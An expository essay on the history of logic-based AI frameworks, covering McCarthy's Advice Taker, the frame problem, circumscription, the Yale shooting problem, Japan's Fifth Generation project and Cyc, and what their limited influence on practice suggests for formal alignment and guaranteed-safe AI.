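# Why grand formal frameworks in AI rarely changed practice, and what that means for formal alignment

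## What a grand formal framework is and what it means to change practice

In artificial intelligence, a grand formal framework is a single mathematical language or theory meant to explain all, or nearly all, intelligent behaviour, or what makes such behaviour safe. From the late 1950s, several research groups tried to build one, usually out of formal logic. The largest efforts cost hundreds of millions of dollars. These frameworks changed little in the daily work of most people who built AI systems, although many pieces of them ended up in ordinary software. Some researchers now have two similar ambitions: to develop a mathematical theory of alignment (roughly, of why an AI system would pursue the aims its designers intend) and to deploy AI systems together with proofs that they are safe. Whether the older record should worry anyone working on these depends on why the earlier frameworks had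 such a limited effect.

### The Advice Taker

Logicism, in AI, is the programme of stating what an agent knows as sentences of formal logic and deriving its conclusions and actions by inference. It began with John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), which described the Advice Taker, a program he had not yet written. His worked example is a person who is sitting at a desk at home, has a car there, and wants to get to the airport.

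A formal language is a notation with exact rules for what counts as a sentence. In McCarthy's notation some of the facts look like this:

| Sentence | Reading |
|---|---|
| at(I, desk) | I am at the desk |
| at(desk, home) | The desk is at home |
| at(car, home) | The car is at home |
| at(home, county) | Home is in the county |
| at(airport, county) | The airport is in the county |
| walkable(home) | One can walk about within the home |
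| drivable(county) | One can drive about within the county |
| want(at(I, airport)) | I want to be at the airport |

A system's axioms are the sentences it takes as given. McCarthy called them premises and listed sixteen, some of them facts like these and others general rules. Later researchers call the store that holds them a knowledge base. Deduction means deriving a new sentence from sentences in the store, one that must be true if they are.

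The deduction starts with a rule that a person can walk between any two things in a walkable place, provided the person is at the starting point. Home is walkable and contains both the desk and the car, so I can walk from the desk to the car. By another rule, a person who has gone somewhere is then at that place, so after the walk I am at the car. The rule for driving has the same form, but also requires that the car is at the starting place and I am at the car. The county is drivable and contains both home and the airport, so I can drive from the car to the airport. Another premise is that if one action leads from situation A to situation B, and a second leads from B to C, then doing both in order leads from A to C. By the last premise, if the present situation allows a two-step plan that ends in something I want, I should do the first step. The program therefore deduces do(go(desk, car,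 walking)) and carries it out.

McCarthy knew that none of this was hard. He wanted a program that people could improve "merely by making statements to it". Someone who wanted the Advice Taker to consider the bus would add a few sentences about buses, knowing little or nothing about how the program worked. He also required that the premises, apart from the goal and the person's current location, be general enough to be stored in memory before the problem came up, because otherwise the programmer would have solved the problem in advance.

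In *Discussion of the Paper*, the record of the symposium exchange, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Some of his complaints were about the example: a taxi might be cheaper, and the premises don't mention time. (They also don't state what a journey leaves unchanged, an omission researchers later called the frame problem.) His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to find the few relevant to getting to the airport, a problem McCarthy had left for another paper. McCarthy replied that the conceptual difficulties already arise in the small example, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity. More than thirty years later, McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, judged the Advice Taker "still far from being immediately realizable".

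He wrote in 1958 that the logic was meant to be faultless, "although its premises cannot be guaranteed". That concession applies far beyond the airport example. Deduction guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true, and it cannot establish that a premise, such as the car being at home, is true.

### Frameworks and techniques

Programs that worked with formal logic existed before the Advice Taker. Newell, Simon and Shaw had one that proved theorems of logic, and Gelernter had one for geometry. McCarthy pointed out that the formal system was the subject matter of those programs, and that the know-how for finding a proof was in ordinary code. He wanted to express the facts, the goals and as much of the know-how as possible in one language, whatever the subject. This breadth distinguishes a framework from a technique. A framework has unlimited or very wide scope and is presented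 as unifying what other people treat as separate problems, whereas a technique handles a bounded class of problems, with no claim about the rest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), McCarthy held that implementing reasoning about a domain requires first having a logical account of it, even if the finished program proves no theorems. The entry calls this controversial and gives machine learning as the obvious counterexample, because the programs it produces typically have no discernible relation to logic.

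The programming language Prolog shows how a technique can come out of a framework. Its sentences are Horn clauses, simple if-then statements with a single conclusion. This restriction lets a programmer foresee how a deduction will proceed, but it makes many facts awkward to express. In his 1990 paper, McCarthy credited this style of programming with many successful applications but doubted that it would dominate AI. He sorted the uses of logic into levels and aimed for the highest, a database of general facts about the world that any program could use. That level was "still a goal". The logic-based systems people had built relied on sentences that were true only within the narrow domain of one program.

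Richmond Thomason drew a similar distinction from the perspective of philosophy in *Remarks on "Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense," by John McCarthy*. He told a symposium in 2007 that a typical project in philosophical logic took a single construction such as tense, altered classical logic in a few simple ways, and tested the result on a few invented inferences. McCarthy was asking for coverage of entire domains of reasoning, which Thomason said needs a scientific community, while the older projects had needed only individuals. A framework is therefore harder to adopt than a technique. One engineer can try Prolog for a week and then drop it, but a general database of common sense becomes useful only after many people have committed to it.

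Under this distinction, Prolog's applications count as a success for Prolog, but they would count as a success for logicism as a framework only if they were steps toward the general database, which is not how McCarthy described them.

### Verification, specification, world model, alignment

In present-day work, formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a stated requirement. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the standard form as M ⊨ P, which reads "the model M satisfies the property P". The statement often includes an explicit description E of the system's surroundings. If M is a device driver, for example, E might be a model of the operating system. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites a full-sized example, seL4, which is an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). Its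 developers checked it against a formal specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations.

A specification, the P in the formula, states precisely what a system must or must not do. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the people it should serve. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) adopts this distinction from older engineering. A proof provides only verification, so a chatbot could provably meet a specification that fails the people it should serve.

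For the purposes of a proof, a world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which a system acts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. These approaches have three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that supplies the proof or bound. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so McCarthy's concession about premises applies fully here. The kernel's developers had a fixed, known model of the machine, whereas a robot's designers know its surroundings only in part. Confusingly, "world model" also commonly means a model that predicts the consequences of actions and so helps a system plan, as in Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026). Such a model may be accurate and still contain nothing a verifier can reason about.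 *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that fit both meanings, which agents learn from experience and people can also analyse formally.

Alignment is the least settled of these terms. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports a working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which researchers use because they still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, current systems have. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) finds that the word covers three ideals: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that it does not worsen undesirable social trends, and that a very capable system does not optimise for things that would lead it to take control from humans. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on the third. The word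 "intended" is also ambiguous because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, an intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Researchers in alignment theory, the search for mathematical foundations for why a system would pursue its designers' aims, therefore have to choose a target before they can prove anything about it, whereas the target in the airport example could be stated in one line.

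### Four grades of influence

Practice here means the methods, tests and tools that people use to build and deploy AI systems. A framework can affect practice to very different degrees.

| Grade | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited only | The complete Advice Taker, which was still only a proposal in 1990 | Papers mention the idea, but no system, tool or test depends on it |
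| Used inside its own community | The logical formalization of common sense, which philosophers were "still ignoring" in 2007 by Thomason's account | Conferences, test problems and software whose users are mostly the people who develop them |
| Absorbed as a component | Commercial kits for building expert systems, which stored facts in logical form but kept tight control over inference | Code, manuals and design histories of tools whose users may never have heard of the framework |
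| Standard method under its own name | Safety specifications in automated controller design, which Dalrymple and colleagues call routine | Recurring engineering budgets, and tests that builders run before release as a matter of course |

A framework is isolated when it stays at the second grade, where its own community does most of the developing and citing. Thomason's remark is only a partial measure of isolation, since he was talking about philosophers, and engineers might have behaved differently. A framework is absorbed when people build parts of it into ordinary tools but drop its overall aim. One framework can be at several grades at once. For example, nobody had built the whole Advice Taker by 1990, but companies were already selling software that kept facts separate from rules and expressed the facts in logic.

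Funding is ambiguous evidence that a framework changed practice. When Bar-Hillel attacked McCarthy's "programme", McCarthy asked whether he meant a bunch of cards or "a project that you get money for". A research grant is evidence only of the second, and shows what a funder hoped for. A company that pays for a tool year after year out of its engineering budget has presumably found a use for it. Deployments count for more than demonstrations for the same reason. The tests that builders run are perhaps the best evidence, because testing takes time and builders have little reason to do it unless they find it useful.

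People do cite out of politeness, or at least for reasons that have little to do with influence. In *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues asked 9,380 researchers how much particular references in their 2015 papers had influenced their research choices. The researchers rated 17,154 references and said that 54% had minor or very minor influence, where "very minor" meant that the paper would have been much the same without the reference. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of earlier studies, reaches the same conclusion from other evidence, including hand-labelled citations and automatic classifiers.

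In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, references to heavily cited works were more likely to have had a major influence. The estimated chance was 6.2% for a work with one citation, 15.6% for a work with 1,000 and 20.6% for a work with 10,000. Even for the most cited works, then, about four in five references had less than a major influence. Another survey, *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016), asked researchers to compare pairs of papers, and their judgements of impact tracked citation counts only when both papers were their own.

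Citation counts can also understate influence, and for the history of logical AI this may be the worse error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, 35 of the 58 references in a 1969 paper by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were to philosophical logic, compared with 12 of 522 in a sample from the first conference on knowledge representation, in 1989. But the later authors were citing computer scientists who had themselves taken ideas from the philosophers, so part of the philosophers' influence no longer showed up in the count. All these figures also come from people who write papers, which many people who build and deploy software never do.

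We need to explain why logicism as a whole stayed largely within its own community while others adopted parts of it, and whether the same cause would affect alignment theory and guaranteed safe AI. One explanation is that logic was the wrong theory of thinking, so no amount of money or patience would have made the framework work. A second attributes the outcome to research communities and their incentives, meaning what researchers rewarded in one another's work and what funders and builders were willing to pay for. A third is that logical AI failed much less than people suppose, because parts of it succeeded and people stopped calling those parts AI once they worked.

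## The attempt to write common sense in logic

After the 1958 symposium, logicists mostly followed McCarthy's lead and worked on small examples for the next thirty years. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) presented *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* partly as an answer to Bar-Hillel. The paper divides the problem of intelligence into an epistemological part, which is to represent the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts written down, and a heuristic part, which is to find that solution. It addresses only the epistemological part and illustrates it with an imagined "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me" and which never searches for a plan. A person gives the program a proof that some action will achieve a goal, and the program checks the steps and then acts.

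This put aside Bar-Hillel's main objection, which was about finding the relevant facts, and left the question of whether anyone could write the facts down properly.

McCarthy and Hayes considered avoiding that question by letting programs evolve through mutation in a demanding environment. They thought this might work, but it seemed dangerous because the designer would not understand the resulting program, which "might get out of control".

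### Situations, actions and fluents

Their language is called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant, so the axioms give only some of the facts about it. A fluent is anything that can differ from one situation to another, such as whether it is raining in a given place. The term result(a, s) names the situation that follows when someone carries out action a in situation s. Since the result is itself a situation, these terms can be nested. For example, result(drive, result(walk, s0)) is the situation after walking and then driving, starting from s0.

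Every changeable fact takes the situation as an extra argument. Nobody can be at the desk and at the car at once, but at(I, desk, s0) and at(I, car, s1) can both be true. General laws look like this one, about opening a safe (slightly simplified):

has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, safe) ∧ at(p, safe, s) → open(safe, result(unlock(safe, k), s))

If person p is at the safe in situation s and has a key k that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p unlocks it with k. To show that a plan works, one deduces that the goal holds in the plan's last situation.

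### The frame problem

One example in the 1969 paper is a phone call. The caller has a telephone and a phone book, and the other person is at home and listed in the book. Looking up a number tells the caller what it is, and dialling the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. McCarthy and Hayes could not deduce the conversation from these seemingly sufficient premises, because nothing in them ruled out that the telephone was gone or the other person had left the house once the caller had looked up the number. They completed the proof by adding a premise that, after looking up a number, the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still at home, which they admitted was "quite ad hoc".

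Such statements are called frame axioms, and the frame problem is that there are far too many of them. McCarthy and Hayes calculated that n actions and m fluents, or changeable facts, might require mn frame axioms. A household robot with 50 actions and 200 fluents could therefore need up to 10,000. If each action changes three facts, that removes only 150 of them. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, double the count because a fact can stay true or stay false, which gives the robot about 20,000. Their example is an object's colour, which stays the same when someone picks the object up, opens a door, walks the dog or elects a new prime minister of Canada.

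Most working programs never had this problem. A program can keep its picture of the world in memory, overwrite the items that an action changes and leave the rest alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this the "sleeping dog" strategy, a name it takes from Drew McDermott, and reports that most symbolic AI programs use some version of it. McCarthy and Hayes had themselves proposed something similar, which was to treat an action as an assignment in a programming language, such as location(p) := y, because an assignment changes one variable and no others. This is enough for a planner that starts from complete information and only reasons forward. The logicists wanted facts that a program could also use to reason backward or with incomplete information, so they needed to state inertia as a principle.

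The phone call raised another difficulty, which researchers came to call the qualification problem. The page might be missing from the book, the caller might be blind, someone might have inked out the number, or the telephone system might be out of order. The list has no end, so nobody can write a premise about dialling that covers every exception. McCarthy and Hayes sketched an operator, "normally", that would let a program conclude that the call would probably succeed unless it had information about a fault. They warned that the idea might "prove useless".

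### Circumscription and default logic

Both difficulties require conclusions that hold unless there is evidence against them. Classical logic does not allow such conclusions because it is monotonic, meaning that adding an axiom never removes a conclusion. In everyday reasoning, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, a student who normally meets an adviser on Thursdays expects a meeting next Thursday, but drops the expectation on hearing that the adviser will be away. This kind of inference is called nonmonotonic.

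Three logics of this kind appeared in 1980: McCarthy's circumscription, Raymond Reiter's default logic, and a system by McDermott and Jon Doyle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic-based AI, some of the pressure to develop them came from Marvin Minsky, who had used monotonicity as an argument against logic in 1974. Existing software also contributed. When a flight database finds no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna, it answers that there is none, although nobody has entered a sentence saying so. Reiter's logic drew heavily on attempts to explain how such databases worked, so in this case, at least, practice influenced theory before theory had much to offer practice.

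In default logic, a theory consists of ordinary axioms and default rules. A rule has the form "if you believe α, and β is consistent with what you believe, then believe γ". An extension is a set of beliefs that contains the axioms, everything that follows from them, and everything the rules add. Some theories have several extensions. Suppose Quakers are pacifists by default, Republicans are not pacifists by default, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either rule blocks the other, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. If we accept only what is in every extension, we conclude nothing about Nixon's pacifism, which seems right.

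Circumscription gets a similar effect by counting exceptions. In logic, a model of some axioms is a complete way things could be that makes all the axioms true (this is a different sense from "world model"). McCarthy added a predicate AB, for "abnormal", and stated inertia once for all facts f, actions a and situations s:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

A fact that holds before an action still holds afterwards, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that action in that situation. This sentence replaces the robot's 10,000, leaving only the exceptions to list, such as that being awake is abnormal with respect to going to sleep. Circumscribing AB, the abnormality predicate, means considering only the minimal models, in which as little as possible is abnormal. A model is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows if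 it is true in every minimal model.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, noticed that hardly anyone had checked whether this worked. Logicians studied the technical properties of the new logics, while people with practical problems wrote default rules and trusted that the logic would support them. So the two Yale researchers wrote out a very small case with a person, a gun and three actions: load, wait and shoot. Their axioms amount to this:

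1. The person is alive in situation s0.
2. After a load action, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when a shoot action happens, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shooting.
4. Facts that are not abnormal persist (the inertia sentence above).

Loading the gun in situation s0 leads to s1, waiting leads to s2, and shooting leads to s3. No axiom mentions waiting, because nothing is supposed to happen during it. Everyone expects the person who was shot to be dead in s3.

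Working forward in time gives that answer. We need not treat being alive as abnormal with respect to loading, so the person is alive in s1, and by axiom 2 the gun is loaded. The wait requires no abnormality either, so in s2 the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded. By axiom 3, the person is then dead in s3, which requires one abnormality.

But suppose we start from the end and assume that being alive is not abnormal with respect to the shot. Then, by axiom 3, the gun cannot have been loaded in s2. It was loaded in s1, so by axiom 4 being loaded must have been abnormal with respect to waiting. The person survives, and there is again one abnormality.

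| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| s0, at the start | alive | alive |
| s1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| s2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| s3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | being alive, when shot | the gun's being loaded, during the wait |

Every model has at least one abnormality. If the gun is still loaded in s2, the shot produces one, and if it isn't, the wait has already produced one. Since each model in the table has exactly one abnormality, and the two differ, both models are minimal. Circumscription supports only conclusions that hold in both, so the only conclusion it supports about whether the person survives in s3 is that they are either alive or dead.

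Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two outcomes in default logic and in McDermott's nonmonotonic logic. The problem remained when they changed the notation for time to a simplified version of the logic in McDermott's *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (1982). It is subtler than the Nixon case, in which two rules support opposite conclusions. Here a single rule causes the conflict, because applying it to one moment creates an exception at another.

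In *temporal reasoning and default logic* (1986), a message to the two researchers about their report, McCarthy agreed that circumscription, combined with the existing theories of abnormality, gave the wrong answer in some cases. He wrote that it "isn't presently clear" whether to change the logic, the theories or both.

### The repairs and what they cost

Yoav Shoham proposed fixing this by preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This preference selects the intended model, where the abnormality happens at the shot, over the unintended one, where it happens earlier, during the wait. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that if several years passed between loading and shooting, one would reasonably doubt that the gun was still loaded. The preference also gives odd results when one reasons backward. If a car parked on Monday is missing on Friday, the preference implies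 that the thief came at the last possible moment.

Vladimir Lifschitz instead extended circumscription so that whoever writes a theory can specify the order in which to minimize abnormalities, for example earlier ones first. This handles the shooting example. But McCarthy had hoped for one simple addition to logic that would suit any subject, and now each subject needed its own ordering, justified on other grounds. As Hanks and McDermott put it, "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around". This is a serious objection to circumscription as an account of how people jump to conclusions, but it matters less to someone who has already decided which conclusions are reasonable and wants to write that decision down exactly. McDermott publicly gave up the logicist programme in 1987.

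Others kept working on the problem. Baker and Ginsberg remarked in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* that the Yale paper had produced such a "flurry of responses" that it was hard to see what another could add, but they proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. Andrew Baker's version adds axioms guaranteeing that a situation exists for every combination of facts, even if nothing ever brings it about. Every model therefore includes a situation in which the person is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting in that situation is abnormal. Letting the gun unload itself during the wait adds an abnormality without avoiding this one, so the unintended model is not minimal. The drawback is that the robot with 200 facts needs 2²⁰⁰ hypothetical situations.

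Other researchers minimized uncaused changes, which directly rules out the gun unloading itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this approach as the most likely to last. It also reports Leora Morgenstern's objections that the early causal theories could not reason from an outcome back to earlier events, and that accounts based on the situation calculus did not seem to extend to simultaneous actions or to agents who lack information.

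Researchers tested each proposal on a growing collection of puzzles. The entry lists fifteen, among them the Stolen Car, the Stuffy Room, the Walking Turkey and the Stanford Murder Mystery. This was a better method because anybody could check whether a new logic gave the intuitive answer. But the people who used the puzzles were mostly those who designed the logics, and engineers who had to deliver a robot had little reason to care about the puzzles.

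### Successor-state axioms

The repair that became standard in textbooks, which Reiter published in 1991, uses ordinary monotonic logic. Part of the idea was already in print. Schubert's *monotonic solution of the frame problem* credits Andrew Haas with proposing, in 1987, axioms that state what must have happened for a given change to occur. For example, if a robot is holding an object in one situation and not in the next, the action between them must have been putting the object down. It follows that no other action makes the robot let go, so nobody has to list the others.

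Reiter turned this into a general recipe. For a fluent F, let P(a, s) stand for all the conditions under which action a makes F true in situation s, and N(a, s) for all those under which it makes F false. Assume that F never changes in any other way. Then:

F(result(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

Under a successor-state axiom, a fact is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. In the textbook's example, an object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was a bomb going off beside it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. The robot needs 200 of these axioms, one for each fact, plus 50 that define when each action is possible and a routine set that makes differently named actions distinct. The successor-state axioms stay short as long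 as few actions affect any one fact.

The shooting problem then disappears. The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it or if it was loaded before. The person is alive after an action if they were alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. Waiting appears in neither axiom, so the gun stays loaded, the person dies, and the axioms allow no second model.

This depends on the assumption that P and N are complete. Whoever writes the axiom for "loaded" assumes that nothing else can load or unload the gun. If somebody then mentions that a child took the bullets out, a default can be withdrawn, but here the new fact contradicts the theory, and somebody has to rewrite the axiom. A program can easily regenerate it from a revised list of effects, but this happens outside the logic. McCarthy had wanted to improve a program merely by making statements to it, which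 is not enough in Reiter's solution when the axiom itself has to change.

The recipe also requires that no action make a fact both true and false at once, and that each action have definite effects. Brachman and Levesque show that it fails for tossing a coin, because one can write only that the result is heads or tails. Their basic version also leaves out durations, simultaneous actions, continuous processes such as a bath filling, and events caused by anyone else, although extensions deal with many of these. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, adds that the axioms solve only the representational side of the frame problem. The inferential side remains because, to know the robot's whole situation after ten actions, a program would still have to work through 200 axioms ten times, mostly to confirm that facts had not changed.

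People did build software on this foundation. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, describe GOLOG, a programming language for high-level robot control, and illustrate it with an example involving two blocks. The programmer supplies the axioms and a procedure such as "while there is a block on the table, remove one", and the interpreter, which can run in Prolog, deduces a sequence of actions that carries it out.

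### The Naive Physics Manifesto

Hayes's Naive Physics Manifesto of 1978 called for a single formal theory that covered, in reasonable detail, everything ordinary people know about the physical world, such as how liquids spread, what holds things up, and what it means for one object to be inside another. He argued that the theory had to be large because it had to be dense, with many axioms for each concept. A few axioms about "inside" are also true of many relations that have nothing to do with being inside, so they hardly fix what the word means. Only a large number of facts linking it to containers, openings, liquids and movement would fix its meaning.

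Hayes wanted people to postpone all programming until the theory was largely complete. He thought people who got a program working would wrongly believe its representation was correct, and that the shortcuts needed to make it run would damage the theory. He used logic as a neutral way to set out what the program would have to know, much as a formal definition of a programming language sets out what a compiler must do. He did not assume that the eventual program would prove theorems or even contain formulas. A committee would write the theory. Each member would take one cluster of related concepts, and they would meet occasionally to fit the clusters together.

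Researchers admired the manifesto and discussed it widely, but few acted on it. Hayes worked out one cluster himself, in a long paper on liquids. The committee never formed. By the late 1990s perhaps a dozen researchers, even on a generous count, had done the kind of work he had in mind. They had mostly limited it to microworlds, each covering a small range of phenomena. A larger group studied qualitative physics but concentrated on algorithms and, increasingly, specialized engineering applications. People who see a gardener tie a tall plant to a stake can say what would go wrong if the stake only rested on the soil, or if the string were far too long. Twenty years after the manifesto, nobody knew how to write down the knowledge behind those answers.

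The size of the task explains much of this, and so does the order of work. Hayes asked people to spend years on axioms before anyone could run anything, so contributors had no working program to show and no way to test the axioms. It was also unclear what the theory was supposed to describe, because people's beliefs about physics differ, contradict one another and include bits of school science. The Cyc project, the largest attempt to enter common sense by hand, began in 1984 under other leadership and built software as it went.

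### Where the research stood by 2024

The technical frame problem is no longer a serious obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it as "more-or-less solved", with several methods that are good enough for logic-based AI. There is still dispute over the wider question that philosophers gave the same name: how a reasoner can tell what is relevant without considering everything. This question is close to the objection Bar-Hillel raised in 1958.

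Nonmonotonic logic remains an active field with many competing foundations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic-based AI, last revised in February 2024. Many of its early developers had hoped it would offer a general and efficient way to reason under uncertainty, but by the end of the 1980s numerical probability was practical to compute with and clearly better for many applications. Work on McCarthy's larger aim of formalizing common sense has mostly moved into knowledge representation, a field more directly concerned with applications. The entry still describes the work on actions and plans as the best-developed extension of formal methods beyond mathematics, and it credits formalization with smaller successes in robot planning and in reasoning about physical devices. Thomason had expected results on about this scale. He compared logicist AI to earlier attempts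 by Russell and Carnap to settle the great philosophical questions with logic. Those attempts mostly failed, but they gave philosophers better tools for questions of moderate size.

By that standard the research did well, but few people outside it needed the results. Researchers who build robots without symbolic representations don't encounter the logical frame problem in their daily work.

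## What Japan's Fifth Generation project and Cyc spent and produced

The research on actions and defaults cost little because it consisted mostly of papers about small examples. Two projects begun in the 1980s spent far more on logic. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build computers whose basic operation would be logical inference. In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat left Stanford to start Cyc, a hand-written store of the common-sense knowledge that a program like the Advice Taker would need.

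Cyc owed its early funding partly to the Japanese project. According to a June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake their computer industry. American companies responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that housed Cyc for its first ten years.

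### Money, people and plans

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the Japanese investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Companies and universities sent researchers to the project's institute, ICOT, for limited periods, so more people than that learned the technology. The New York Times estimated hundreds, perhaps thousands.

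Copeland's *CYC*, a philosopher's review of the project, gives Cyc's initial budget as $50 million. Liu's 2025 history, *Cyc*, gives the total after forty years as $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or about $100,000 per person-year. If the Japanese staff stayed near 100 for a decade, the Fifth Generation project used about 1,000 person-years at four times Cyc's cost per person-year, but its budget also paid for building computers.

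MITI's project had three stages. Engineers first developed logic programming on single processors, then moved to many processors working in parallel, and concentrated on software and applications only in the last stage. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who headed the project, told Creative Computing (1984) that anyone who wanted short-term benefits didn't "need a national cooperative project".

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes an attempt to fix two weaknesses of expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. These programs were brittle, meaning they failed on cases their builders had not foreseen, and adding knowledge to them took a lot of labour. A program with broad general knowledge could use it when its specialist rules didn't cover a case. It would also be easier to extend, because a person could often copy a similar entry and change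 a few details.

Cyc's developers planned to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia and the knowledge its writers assumed readers already had. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. They estimated that the work would take 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day, and they hoped to finish it in roughly a decade.

One of their examples, which came from McCarthy, shows how much writers leave out. It has two sentences: Napoleon died on St. Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Readers infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To make the same inference, a program needs background knowledge: that people react only to events they are aware of, that nobody can be in two places at once, that news of famous people's deaths travels, and that an old enemy would want to hear it.

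Unusually, Lenat and his colleagues wrote down what would count against Cyc. They expected the number of new common-sense entries per article to fall from dozens to about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles. They also wrote that if they could not soon represent one article from each of about 400 kinds, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". But by 1990 they had changed the target from the knowledge in encyclopedias to the knowledge encyclopedias leave out, so nobody could apply these tests as written.

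### The parallel inference machines

ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the project's central idea as "logical inference using knowledge bases". Engineers would use one logic programming language at every level, from the operating system to the applications, and design the hardware to run it. Any gain in the speed of running this language would then speed up all the software written in it.

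The language was KL1. Its programs, like Prolog's, are made of if-then rules, but each KL1 rule has an extra condition called a guard. When a rule's guard succeeds, the program commits to that rule and discards the alternatives, whereas Prolog goes back and tries another rule if its choice leads nowhere. Commitment makes parallel work much easier, because no processor has to undo steps whose results other processors have already used. However, a KL1 program can miss an answer that follows logically from its rules, unless the programmer writes the search explicitly. Bibel (1992) admitted in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that KL1 was not a pure logical language but thought it the best compromise available at the time.

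The engineers built several parallel inference machines with about 1,000 processors in total, including one model with 512 and another with 256. They wrote an operating system, PIMOS, in about 133,000 lines of KL1, and added a database, a language for representing knowledge and a theorem prover called MGTP. The prototype reached its target of 100 million logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one application of a rule. They also wrote experimental programs for legal reasoning, genetic data and automatic programming.

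ICOT reports that MGTP ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one processor of the same machine. This was impressive for parallel programming, since the usual ideal is 256 times. However, a comparison within one machine is no evidence that a customer would have done better with an inference machine than with a commercial computer.

Ordinary computers were improving quickly. Bibel favoured specialized machines, but he explained that by the time one is ready, general-purpose machines have become fast enough to make up for their lack of specialization. Suppose a special processor runs logic programs ten times as fast as an ordinary one made with the same technology. If ordinary processors double in speed every eighteen months, they close the gap in about five years, and designing the special processor and writing its operating system can easily take that long. Companies that sell ordinary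 processors to a mass market can also use the revenue to develop the next model, while the inference machines had no comparable market.

Bibel still expected machines dedicated to logic to win eventually, though he called this speculation.

### The evaluations of 1992

In 1992 the organizers held a workshop to evaluate the project. They asked overseas researchers who had collaborated with the project for their opinions, according to Uchida and Fuchi's *Preface* to the proceedings. These evaluators knew the work well but were hardly independent. Bibel, a German specialist in automated deduction, wrote that he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979 and that readers might consider his judgement biased.

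Bibel considered four ways to judge the project. An accountant would compare the results with the 1981 targets, and Bibel's impression was that the project had met all the core ones. A journalist would compare the results with public expectations, which Bibel thought were exaggerated, partly because people had mistaken a long-range vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. An economist would have to call it "a total failure", since its economic impact was "probably close to zero". Bibel preferred to ask, as a scientist, what the world would have lacked without the project, and on that basis he judged it an outstanding success.

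Bibel's technical case was that the project had answered two standard objections to logic as a programming language. Critics said it was unsuitable for software that constantly changes its internal state, but PIMOS was a working operating system written almost entirely in KL1. They also said it was inefficient, but the applications ran fast. These results are real, but his further claim that logic makes programmers more productive "by orders of magnitude" has much weaker support. He based it on how much software the engineers had produced in about two and a half years, without comparing them with a team writing the same programs in a conventional language.

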